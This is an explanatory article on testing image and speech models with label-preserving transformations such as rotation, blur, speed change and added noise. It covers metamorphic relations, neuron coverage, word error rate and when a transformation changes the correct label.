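# Testing Speech and Image Models with Label-Preserving Transformations

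## What a transformation-based test generator does

A transformation-based test generator makes new test inputs for a speech or image model by altering inputs with known correct answers. It might tilt a photograph by a few degrees or speed up a recording slightly, run the model on the altered version, and check that the model's answer stays the same. Software engineers have used this idea, called metamorphic testing, on ordinary programs since the late 1990s. Since 2017 researchers have applied it to neural networks, often while measuring how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests exercise.

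The technique addresses a shortage of labels. A label is the correct answer for an input, such as the digit 7 for a picture of a handwritten seven, or the words in a recorded sentence. Developers usually train a model on one part of a labelled collection, test it on another part, and report the share of test inputs it gets right. The test part is small compared with the variety of inputs the model will receive in use. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, which cannot include every slant, pen width and scanner fault.

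Gathering more inputs is often easy, but someone has to label them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, write that obtaining large, representative test sets with correct labels is "often unfeasible or extremely onerous". Labeling is slow even for experts in some tasks. For example, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, describe a security professional who has to run a program file in a monitored sandbox to find out whether it is malicious.

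### Getting correct answers from a metamorphic relation

A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a system's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a function that accepts or rejects a system's observed behaviour, though it may give no ruling on some behaviours. The paper contrasts this with the "ground truth", an ideal oracle that is always right but that nobody has outside trivial cases. Testers usually have a person check outputs by hand instead, which becomes expensive when a program can produce a new input every second.

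A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a stated way. It serves as a partial oracle and takes less work than a full one. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a program that computes sines. Few people can tell whether −0.5365 is right for sin(12), but sin(x) = sin(π − x) holds for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, but agreement doesn't prove the program correct, since one that always returned zero would also pass.

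Labelled seeds close much of that gap. The generator makes new inputs from seeds, which are existing inputs with known correct answers. If a five-degree rotation should not change which digit a picture shows, the rotated picture has the same label as the seed. The tester can then compare the model's output with the correct answer as well as with its output for the seed. The tester can also catch a model that gives the same wrong answer for both pictures, because that model already fails on the seed.

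The original argument for the method was that a passed test still contains useful information. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, show this with a faulty binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Their version skips one entry too many when it moves to the upper half. On the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 at position six. The tester can use that result to choose the next tests, because searches for 18 and 40 should then return positions five and seven. The program fails to find either number.

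A relation need not demand identical outputs. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested networks that compute a steering angle from a road image, a task in which several slightly different answers are acceptable. Their tool, DeepTest, therefore accepts the output $\theta_t$ for an altered image when

$$(\hat{\theta} - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the human driver's angle, $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's average squared error on the original images, and λ is a tolerance that the tester sets. A small λ produces false alarms and a large one lets real errors through. No λ rescues a relation that does not hold in the first place, though. When a road image turns by 30 degrees, Tian and colleagues point out, the right steering angle depends on what the image contains, so they restrict their bug reports to milder changes.

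### One image and one sentence through the loop

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels. An MNIST digit is a 28 × 28 grid, or 784 numbers, each from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue.

Suppose the seed is a picture of a 7 and the network correctly outputs 7. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) starts only from seeds that the network already handles correctly, so it is reasonable to attribute any later error to the alteration. The generator picks a transformation, here rotation, and a parameter, say ten degrees, and computes a new grid. To a person, the result is still plainly a 7. The network scores each of the ten digits, and 1 now has the highest score. The generator compares 1 with the inherited label 7 and records a failed test. If the network had output 7, the test would have passed, and the generator might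 have kept the rotated image to transform again.

Sound takes a little more preparation. A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples, taken thousands of times a second. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, a three-second sentence becomes 48,000 numbers. Many speech recognisers (models that turn recorded speech into text) first convert this list into a spectrogram. They cut the recording into overlapping slices of perhaps 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and calculate how much energy each slice has at each frequency. Side by side, the slices form a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other, about 300 columns wide for three seconds. Some recognisers condense each column further into a short list of coefficients. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) applies its transformations to the audio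 before this conversion, so the altered recording passes through the same steps as a real one.

Let the seed be a recording of "turn off the light in the kitchen", which the recogniser transcribes perfectly. The generator speeds it up by ten per cent. A listener hears the same sentence from a slightly hurried speaker, but the recogniser now outputs "to turn of the light in kitchen". A transcript can be partly right, so the comparison needs a graded measure, and the usual one is the word error rate (WER):

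$$WER = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct text. Here it added "to", replaced "off" with "of", and left out the second "the". Three errors against the seven-word correct text give a WER of 3/7, or about 43%. The WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. Du and colleagues count a test as failed when the word or character error rate exceeds a chosen limit, so this test fails if the limit is 20%.

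The choice of limit matters because WER gives every word the same weight. If the recogniser had output "turn on the light in the kitchen", it would have made one error in seven words, about 14%, and passed the test even though the transcript reverses the command. A limit of zero would flag many errors that have nothing to do with the transformation, because the recogniser that Du and colleagues tested, Mozilla's DeepSpeech 0.3.0, already had a WER of 11% on clean, unaltered speech. For one of their experiments, they avoided this problem by choosing 100 seeds with a WER of zero.

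### Coverage in programs and in networks

A generator can make an almost unlimited number of variants of each seed, so it needs a way to choose among them. Many generators use coverage, which in ordinary software testing is the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that the tests have executed. Tests can't find a bug in a branch they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves for only one input value, which random testing will almost never hit.

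This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because the code performs much the same arithmetic on every input. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues examined, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code. The neurons, however, behave differently from one input to another. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the preceding layer, using weights that the network learned in training, and passes the result on. It counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold t. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

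Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. For a test set T and a set of neurons N,

$$NCov(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Pei and colleagues print "for all" in their formula, but it should be "for some" to match their verbal definition and their algorithm. In their toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a second picture activates two of those five and one new neuron, coverage rises to 6/8. A coverage-guided search would keep the second picture and continue altering it, whereas a picture that activated only the same five neurons would not increase coverage.

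The analogy with code is loose. A statement either runs or does not, while the number of activated neurons depends on the tester's choice of t. Programmers also write branches for cases they think need separate treatment, whereas nobody assigned the neurons their roles. The analogy therefore does not establish that unexplored neurons hide errors. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) say the approach assumes a link between higher coverage and more errors, and they list the relation between coverage and the goals of testing among the field's open problems.

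### Validity, label preservation and realism

A mismatch between the output and the inherited label shows an error in the model only if the label is still right. Ordinary programs often reject bad inputs, as when a square-root function raises an exception for a negative number, but a network accepts any grid of numbers of the right shape. Riccio and Tonella note that an animal classifier given a picture of a car will still return some animal.

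They define a valid input as one to which a human can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. Whether that label is the same as the seed's is a separate matter, and so is realism, meaning resemblance to what the model would receive in use. The three can come apart:

| Input | Valid? | Keeps its label? | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spoken command under the noise of a passing lorry, with no word audible | No | No listener can judge | Yes |
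| A handwritten 6 after a half-turn | Yes, as a 9 | No | Yes, it looks like an ordinary 9 |
| A photograph of a dog with bright green fur | Yes | Yes | No |

An invalid input or a changed label can make the generator's verdict misleading. A network that outputs 9 for the upside-down 6 is correct, but the generator records an error. A network that outputs "cat" for the green dog has made a mistake, but a developer may reasonably doubt that it is worth fixing. Riccio and Tonella observe that existing generators do not check validity and assume that the label is preserved. Unless people looked at the inputs, the number of "errors found" in a paper on such a tool is therefore a count of mismatches between the network's output and the expected label.

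### Adversarial attacks and data augmentation

An adversarial attack also alters a correctly classified input, but it searches for the most damaging change within a very small size limit. It typically changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, using the network's gradients (the rates at which its outputs respond to each pixel) to choose the direction of each change. The label stays correct because the picture looks the same. A transformation-based test usually makes a change that people can see or hear, such as one a tilted camera or a noisy room might cause, and it doesn't have to look for the worst case.

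DeepXplore falls somewhere between the two. It follows gradients, as an attack does, but restricts the changes to effects such as altered lighting or a blocked patch of the image. It runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which one disagrees with the rest, so it needs no labels but cannot detect an error they all share. Pei and colleagues present their method as an alternative to adversarial images, because those must stay almost invisible or else need manual checks. Riccio and Tonella group DeepXplore with pixel-altering tools, which they say mainly produce adversarial inputs and suit security testing better than functional testing. They seem to be right about the gradient search, but a uniformly darker road scene is an ordinary input for a car's camera.

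Data augmentation uses the same operations for training instead of testing. Developers rotate, shift or add noise to training inputs, keep the labels, and train the network on the results so that it learns to ignore such changes. They can also retrain a network on images produced by a test generator. Tian and colleagues did this to make a network more robust, and Pei and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 3% from retraining on their generated images. After retraining, the same images can no longer serve as an independent test. A network trained on rotations of up to 15 degrees will probably do well on test rotations within that range, but that result gives little evidence of how it will handle 20 degrees.

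### A short history

Programmers were already checking identities between runs of numerical programs before Chen and colleagues named metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report. According to Segura and colleagues, the report extended the idea from identities to relations of any kind. Their survey covered 119 papers on metamorphic testing up to late 2015, with applications from web services to computer graphics. DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017. In the same year, DeepTest combined it with metamorphic relations and image transformations such as rotation, blur and rain, using a greedy search to pick combinations of transformations that raised coverage. In 2018, DeepHunter introduced a more general search for image classifiers, and DeepCruiser applied the approach to speech, replacing neuron coverage with measures of the states a recogniser passes through as it processes a recording.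 Guo and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2025 and selected 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of deep learning models.

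## Image transformations and when they change the label

DeepHunter offers eight image operations. Translation, scaling, shearing and rotation are affine transformations, which move pixels. Brightness, contrast, blur and noise are pixel-value transformations, which change pixel values in place. Xie and colleagues assume that any one of the eight, with "proper parameters", preserves the meaning of a picture. But an operation often does more to a picture than its name suggests, and for some tasks even a small change alters the correct answer.

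### Moving pixels with a matrix

An affine transformation sends the pixel at (x, y) to a new position:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} a & b & t_x \\ c & d & t_y \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix acts on a pixel's coordinates, not on its value. Tian and colleagues get four operations by filling in the six numbers differently:

| Operation | $x'$ | $y'$ | Parameter |
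|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + t_x$ | $y + t_y$ | shift in pixels |
| Zoom | $s_x x$ | $s_y y$ | scale factor |
| Shear | $x + s_x y$ | $s_y x + y$ | shear factor |
| Rotation | $x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta$ | $x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$ | angle |

A horizontal shear slides each row of an image sideways in proportion to its vertical position. At a factor of −1, the strongest Tian and colleagues use, the bottom row of a 28-row image moves 27 pixels relative to the top row.

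Zoom and rotation both work around the point (0, 0). Image software usually puts that point at the top left corner, so the rotation in the table would move part of the picture out of the frame. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) puts the origin at the centre instead, rotates around it, and then adds the shift.

Take a 28 × 28 picture of a 7, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 27, so that the centre is at (13.5, 13.5). Suppose the top right corner of the 7 is at column 20, row 7. Rows count downwards, so its position relative to the centre is (6.5, −6.5). For a rotation of 15 degrees, the cosine is 0.966 and the sine 0.259:

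$$x' = 6.5 \times 0.966 + 6.5 \times 0.259 = 7.96$$

$$y' = 6.5 \times 0.259 - 6.5 \times 0.966 = -4.60$$

The corner lands at column 21.46, row 8.90. The 7 has tilted clockwise.

Zooming the same 28-pixel-wide picture by a factor of 1.2 leaves only the central 28/1.2 = 23.3 pixels of the seed's width in the frame, cutting about 2.3 pixels from each side. An MNIST digit normally has a blank margin of about four pixels, so it remains intact and would start to lose strokes at a factor of about 1.4. A photograph has no such margin, and the same zoom discards 31% of its area.

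### Interpolation and empty corners

There is no column 21.46. Software therefore usually works backwards: for each pixel of the new grid, it calculates which point of the seed would land there, then mixes the four pixels around that point. Engstrom and colleagues use the common version, bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction p of the way from one column to the next and q of the way from one row to the next, the new value is

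$$I' = (1-p)(1-q)\,I_{00} + p(1-q)\,I_{10} + (1-p)q\,I_{01} + pq\,I_{11}$$

where the first index gives the column (0 for the left one, 1 for the right) and the second the row (0 for the upper one, 1 for the lower). For the new pixel at column 21, row 9, turning back by 15 degrees leads to column 19.58, row 7.21, so p is 0.58 and q is 0.21. If the seed had a white bar one pixel thick in row 7 and black below it, the new value is 0.79 × 255, or about 201. The white line has turned light grey.

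Rotating an image also blurs it slightly, so a network that fails on a tilted 7 may have failed because of the softer edges. A tester can check this by rotating the image 15 degrees and then back. The strokes return to their places but the edges stay soft, so if the network fails on that image too, the tilt isn't needed to explain the failure.

Resampling alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of image change to vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. The largest losses of accuracy, up to 34 percentage points, came from resampling and geometric distortion, including an operation the paper calls "upsample".

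Rotation also leaves the corners of the frame empty. For a square picture the empty share is

$$1 - \frac{2}{1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta}$$

which comes to about 10% at 15 degrees and 15% at 30 degrees. The software has to put something there. Black is harmless on MNIST, where the background is black anyway, but a rotated photograph gets four black triangles that no tilted camera would produce.

Engstrom and colleagues checked whether cropping explained their results. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each picture and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. To prevent cropping, they placed the pictures on a black canvas large enough to hold them after any of these changes, and trained networks on the enlarged pictures. This worst-case accuracy was still low with the canvas, so lost content can't be the main cause. On CIFAR-10,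 a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 7% with the canvas and 3% without it. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 15% with the canvas and 31% without it.

Rotating or shifting a picture leaves empty areas at its borders, and how these are filled affects a model's accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black borders had a worst-case accuracy of 60% on pictures with black borders, but only 41% on pictures with the same angles and shifts whose borders were filled with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A network trained with mirrored borders got 54% with mirrored borders and 41% with black ones. A test generator that fills borders differently from the developer's training pipeline can therefore produce many apparent rotation errors that are actually caused by the border filling.

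Translation can avoid both problems. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shift pictures by whole pixels, which needs no interpolation, and wrap whatever leaves on the right around to the left. But the wrapping leaves a visible seam and can move an object from one edge of the picture to the other.

### Changing pixel values

Brightness and contrast are one linear map, applied to every pixel value v:

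$$v' = \alpha v + \beta$$

β sets the brightness and α the contrast. The result can exceed the maximum of 255, and software then normally clips it to that value. Clipping can erase the very thing the label refers to. Tian and colleagues list a fatal crash in 2016 in which a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Suppose the truck has the value 230 and the sky 250. With β = 30 both become 255, and a human can't see the truck either. With α = 3, every pixel above 85 turns white. A program that forgets to clip and stores each value in a single byte does something stranger: the sky's 280 wraps around to 24, which is almost black.

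The effects of the two parameters also overlap. Multiplying by an α above 1 brightens every pixel that isn't black, so a contrast test that does this is partly a brightness test. To separate the two, the tester can stretch the values around their mean m, with v′ = α(v − m) + m. Changing brightness can also affect contrast. On MNIST, adding 100 turns the black background grey while the white strokes stay at 255, which lowers the contrast.

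A person can still easily read a brightened digit. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, found that an ordinary network could too, with 97% accuracy. But two networks trained to resist small adversarial changes scored 45% and 10%, the latter no better than guessing. They cite earlier work on one such network, which in effect rounded each pixel to black or white around the middle of the scale. That works on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white, but a background brightened past the middle would be treated as ink.

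Blur is a convolution. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of its neighbours, with a small grid of weights K, the kernel, that sum to 1:

$$v'(i,j) = \sum_{a,b} K(a,b)\, v(i+a,\, j+b)$$

A 3 × 3 averaging kernel has nine weights of 1/9. It turns a white line one pixel wide on a black background into a grey band three pixels wide with the value 85. A Gaussian kernel gives nearer pixels more weight. Tian and colleagues also use median and bilateral filters, which they group with the convolutions, although neither is a fixed weighted sum. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which mostly smooths out speckle on a road photograph. But it can delete a digit from a 28 × 28 image, because a stroke two pixels wide fills at most 10 of the 25 places in a 5 × 5 window, so the middle value is black.

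Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel, drawn separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On a black background, clipping changes the negative draws to 0 and leaves the positive ones, so the background brightens by about 0.4σ on average, or 10 grey levels for σ = 25. Testers need to repeat the same draws to reproduce a failure, so Saxena and colleagues fix the random numbers for each picture.

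### Typical ranges

| Operation | Tian and colleagues | Engstrom and colleagues | Wani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3° to 30° | up to 30° either way | 30° either way |
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels on both axes | about 10% of the width and height | 4 to 16 pixels sideways |
| Zoom | 1.5 to 6 | not used | 0.9, then back to full size |
| Shear | −0.1 to −1.0 | not used | not used |
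| Contrast α | 1.2 to 3.0 | not used | not used |
| Brightness β | 10 to 100 | not used | not used |
| Averaging blur | 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 | not used | not used |

A limit in pixels means little without the image size. Engstrom and colleagues scale their limit to the image size, allowing 3 pixels on a 28-pixel digit and 24 on a 299-pixel photograph. Wani and colleagues use the same 16 pixels for models that work at different resolutions, so they compare model families only by the order of their results. Some values in the table are hard to defend as mild. For example, a zoom of 6 would leave only one thirty-sixth of the picture in a frame of fixed size.

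All three teams limit rotations to 30 degrees, and Engstrom and colleagues say they chose small ranges to keep the pictures visually similar to natural ones. The limit is based on the researchers' judgement rather than a measurement of what people can still read.

### How the task decides whether the label holds

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. The same rotation leaves 0, 1 and 8 nearly unchanged and turns a 4 into something that isn't a digit. The range of angles that preserves the label therefore depends on the seed image, even within one task. For a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and cats, a 180-degree rotation never changes the label, though it produces an unusual photograph.

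A transformation that changes the label can stay in the test if the tester knows how the answer changes. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 342 pairs of text images that can be read both upright and upside down. They calculated the second reading by replacing each character with its upside-down counterpart and reversing the order, so 68 becomes 89. Six of the nine vision-language models they tested read at least 93% of the strings correctly in both orientations. If a test generator had kept the upright reading as the label, it would have marked correct answers as errors for every string that reads differently upside down.

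The tester has to supply the rule for how a transformation affects the label, because the models can't. When Wang and colleagues showed models only the upright image and asked what it would read upside down, the best model was right 6% of the time.

Small rotations can also change the label. Suppose a picture shows a cup 20 pixels to the left of a lamp and 100 pixels above it, and the question is whether the cup is to the left of the lamp. After a clockwise rotation by θ, the cup's horizontal position relative to the lamp is −20 cos θ + 100 sin θ, which becomes positive once tan θ exceeds 0.2, at about 11 degrees. A 12-degree rotation, well within the range all three teams use, therefore reverses the correct answer while hardly changing how the picture looks.

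Zooming in can make a label wrong by cropping out objects. A zoom factor of 1.2 removes a twelfth of the image's width or height from each edge. If the label is "bird" and the only bird is in the removed area, the label is now wrong. If the label is the number of birds, cropping out one bird makes it wrong.

Pixel-value transformations keep every object in place, so they are safer for questions about position but less safe for questions about colour, lighting or fine print. A blur that leaves a car recognisable can make its number plate unreadable, and a large β can make an evening scene look like afternoon.

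### Image classifiers of the late 2010s

Engstrom and colleagues measured the accuracy of then-standard classifiers on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by about 10%. The columns below differ only in how thoroughly the researchers searched for failures. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network classified every variant correctly.

| Data | Unaltered | One random variant | Ten random variants | All 775 variants |
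|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The MNIST network classifies 94% of random variants correctly, but for 74% of the digits it misclassifies at least one of the 775 variants. The second figure depends on how many variants are tried, so readers can learn little from a report that a generator "found errors for most seeds" unless it also gives that number.

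The angles at which a network failed did not form one continuous range, so a network that passes at 10 and 20 degrees may still fail at 15. Following the gradient works well for pixel-level attacks, but here it was less effective than picking ten variants at random. It left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 63%, while the random picks lowered it to 20%. The error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a gradient search gets stuck at a local maximum where the error is still low.

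Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet.

Mu and Gilmer published a fixed set of altered test images, MNIST-C. They began with 31 kinds of alteration and kept 15, following four principles: an alteration should make models fail, keep the label for a human, be plausible in practice, and add variety to the set. They checked the labels by looking at the images. An ordinary network that got 99.2% of the original digits right averaged 91.2% on the altered ones, about eleven times as many errors. Its accuracy was 97.7% under shear, 96.0% under zoom and 93.7% under rotation, but only 56.3% under translation.

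Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network got 98.6% of digits right after random shifts of up to 3 pixels. The networks differed, but most of the gap between this and Mu and Gilmer's translation result probably comes from the size of the shift. Mu and Gilmer also tuned each alteration until it exposed weaknesses, so their averages don't estimate how often a digit reader would fail in use. When they trained the network on 30 of the 31 kinds of alteration and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

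### Vision-language models in 2026

These classifiers are long out of date, but the larger and more general open-weight models that researchers tested in 2026 still have the same problem.

Wani and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about pictures from the SEED-Bench collection. They took the model's highest-probability option as its answer, which removes the randomness of generated text, and recorded how often altering a picture changed that answer. They ran this test four times on the smallest Qwen model, with 3,500 images each time.

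| Change | Variants per image | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6.2% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 6.5% | 10.2% | 15.4% |
| Shrinking, then restoring the size | 1 | 7.9% | 7.1% | 11.3% |
| Shrinking, then padding | 2 | 8.0% | 11.4% | 17.8% |
| Rotation by 30° | 2 | 12.2% | 17.3% | 25.9% |
| *Accuracy on unaltered pictures* | | 61.7% | 47.0% | 53.0% |

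The third row is the most informative for a test generator. Shrinking a picture to 90% and enlarging it back to its original size leaves everything in place, so only interpolation alters the image. This changed the Qwen model's answer about as often as shrinking with a padded border did. Interpolation presumably also caused some of the changed answers under rotation.

Wani and colleagues also report that at least one alteration changed the Qwen model's answer for 37.6% of images. That figure includes images on which they wrote messages such as "Answer is B", which changed 19.2% of answers, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to geometry alone. Shifts changed the answer for 16.8% of images and rotations for 16.6%, but each image had eight shifted versions and only two rotated ones.

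Average accuracy hides most of these changes, since 694 of the 27,944 shifts turned a right answer into a wrong one but 618 did the reverse, and accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. A generator that starts only from correctly answered seeds, as DeepHunter does, would have recorded failures for 4.0% of the shifts and 9.1% of the rotations.

Some of these failures may not be real errors, because rotation and translation can change the correct answer to questions about spatial relations. Wani and colleagues concede this and leave a breakdown by question type to future work. As a check, they took 100 images from another dataset, GQA, and applied transformations that don't move anything in the picture. Gaussian blur changed 8.0% of the answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, Gaussian noise 2.9%, and brightness and contrast at most 1.8%. The model is therefore unstable even when the layout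 stays fixed, but the check doesn't show what share of the rotation failures on SEED-Bench were correct responses to a changed picture.

Wani and colleagues use "hidden instability" to mean movement in a model's internal state while its answer stays the same. They measured how far each change moved the state, as a percentage of the typical distance between its states for two unrelated pictures. In the Qwen model, the movement was small for ordinary geometric changes, at 4% for shifts and 9% for rotations, compared with 78% for the written messages.

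Wani and colleagues found that some larger models in both the Qwen and Gemma families were more accurate than smaller ones but changed their answers more often. Saxena and colleagues likewise found no simple relation between size and robustness across 11 open-weight models. Neither result covers the largest commercial models.

Saxena and colleagues' main finding is that how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of mild changes lowered accuracy by at most one point.

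Flipping the picture vertically did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded changes at their strongest setting, and inverting the colours lowered the score by 10.1 points. Saxena and colleagues take the first result as a sign that models rely on pictures being upright. That may be right, but they kept the original answers for every altered picture. A vertical flip swaps "above" and "below", and inverting the colours turns a white car black. Some of the answers marked wrong were therefore probably correct for the altered picture.

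These tests can also make a model's vision look more robust than it is, because a model that answers without using the picture will pass every test that alters the picture. Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions with no picture. The models' scores fell by 44 to 51 points on MMBench, but by only 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set that relies more on reasoning. A low failure rate on questions that models can answer without the picture is therefore weak evidence of robust vision.

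## Audio transformations and when they change the label

A generator for speech has nothing to rotate. It can make a recording louder or quieter, faster or slower, higher or lower, or it can weaken some frequencies and mix in noise. DeepCruiser has operators for all of these, which Du and colleagues sort into four groups:

| Group | Operator | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | ChangeVolume | gain |
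| Volume | LowPassFilter | cutoff frequency |
| Volume | HighPassFilter | cutoff frequency |
| Speed | PitchShift | interval |
| Speed | ChangeSpeed | speed factor |
| Clearness | AddWhiteNoise | noise level |
| Clearness | ExtractHarmonic | not described |
| Unaffected | DRC (dynamic range compression) | compression settings |
| Unaffected | Trim | silence threshold |

Du and colleagues report eight transformations but name nine when they group them. Their table describes eight and omits ExtractHarmonic. In common audio software, this kind of operation keeps sustained tones and removes short bursts and hiss. If DeepCruiser's operator does the same, it could change the label of a speech recording by removing consonants such as "t", which is a short burst, and "s", which is a hiss.

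The table gives no numerical ranges either. DeepCruiser randomly picks a pitch shift's interval or a filter's cutoff, within limits that Du and colleagues say they set carefully so that people still hear the same speech.

### Volume, compression and trimming

Changing the volume multiplies every sample by a gain g. Engineers usually state the gain in decibels (dB), as 20 log₁₀ g, so +6 dB roughly doubles the samples and −20 dB divides them by ten. A 16-bit recording stores values from −32,768 to 32,767, so doubling a peak of 20,000 clips it at the upper limit, as happens with brightness, and the flattened peak adds harsh overtones. Lowering the same recording by 60 dB reduces the peak to 20 and rounds the softest consonants to zero.

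Applying a moderate gain may test very little. Many speech models work with the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, and a gain adds the same constant to all the values. *Wespeaker* (2022), a toolkit for recognising speakers, subtracts each band's average over time, which removes the constant. A fixed filter adds a different constant to each band, and the subtraction removes most of that too. A tester should therefore check the preprocessing before treating a passed volume test as evidence of robustness.

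Dynamic range compression turns down only the loud parts. Above a threshold T, it reduces the excess level by a ratio R:

$$L_{out} = T + \frac{L_{in} - T}{R}$$

With a compression threshold of T = −20 dB and a ratio of R = 4, speech at −8 dB comes out at −17 dB. Software often then amplifies the whole recording to restore the original peak. Here that adds 9 dB, which also raises background hiss from −50 to −41 dB. The gap between speech and hiss therefore shrinks by 9 dB, although Du and colleagues list compression among the transformations that do not affect volume, speed or clearness.

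Trimming cuts the beginning and end of a recording where the level stays below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, it also cuts the soft "f" of "five". Even a trim that removes only silence affects the recurrent network that DeepCruiser tests. The network carries a state from each slice of sound to the next, so without the opening silence it reaches the first word in a different state. If noise is added before trimming, the recording may have no silence left to trim.

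### Low-pass and high-pass filters

A low-pass filter weakens frequencies above a cutoff, and a high-pass filter weakens those below it. The change is gradual. A common design, the Butterworth low-pass filter of order n, multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

$$|H(f)| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (f/f_c)^{2n}}}$$

where $f_c$ is the cutoff. A second-order filter with a cutoff of 3,000 Hz leaves 71% of the amplitude at 3,000 Hz and 24% at 6,000 Hz. Vowels stay clear, but an "s" has most of its energy above 4,000 Hz, so "sail" and "fail" become hard to tell apart, as they were on old telephones. A high-pass filter at 300 Hz does less harm than one might expect. It removes the lowest tone of most voices, but listeners infer the pitch from the overtones that remain.

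Audio classifiers can mislabel a clip after filtering that people hardly notice. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman et al., 2026) tests filters that multiply each frequency band of a spectrogram by its own constant, between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for the whole clip. The paper uses the network's gradients to search for constants that cause an error. Even at small ε, the accuracy of two classifiers fell on all three datasets, which contain environmental sounds, spoken command words and notes from musical instruments.

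The gradient search did significantly better on the environmental sounds and the command words than a random search within the same limits. Engstrom and colleagues found that random picks did better for rotations. One likely reason is that a filter here has 64 or 128 separate constants, too many for random search to cover, while a rotation has one angle.

The label becomes doubtful as ε grows. At ε = 1, the limits allow a filter that sets every band to zero, which leaves a silent clip with no correct label. Dettmer and colleagues say the small changes are not easy to notice and provide listening examples, but they leave a study with human listeners to future work.

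### Adding noise at a chosen ratio

White noise has equal energy at all frequencies on average. A program can make it by drawing a separate random number for each sample. Its effect depends on how strong it is relative to the speech, which engineers express as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Let $P_x$ be the mean of the squared speech samples and $P_r$ the mean of the squared noise samples. If the tester multiplies the noise by g before adding it, its power becomes $g^2 P_r$, and the ratio in decibels is

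$$SNR = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{g^2 P_r}$$

Solving for g gives the scaling that reaches a chosen target:

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_r \cdot 10^{SNR/10}}}$$

If the speech and the unscaled noise have equal power, a target of 20 dB gives g = 0.1. The scaled noise then has a hundredth of the speech's power and a tenth of its amplitude. If the speech has a root-mean-square sample value of 2,000, the scaled noise has a value of 200 at 20 dB, 632 at 10 dB, and 2,000 at 0 dB.

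Silence distorts this calculation. If half of a clip is silent, $P_x$ is only half the power of the speech itself, so a nominal 20 dB is 23 dB while the person is talking. Trimming the silence first reduces the error. Using the same noise level for every clip, regardless of how loud the speech is, works much worse. The noise of 200 that gives 20 dB for one speaker gives 0 dB for another whose speech has a tenth of the amplitude.

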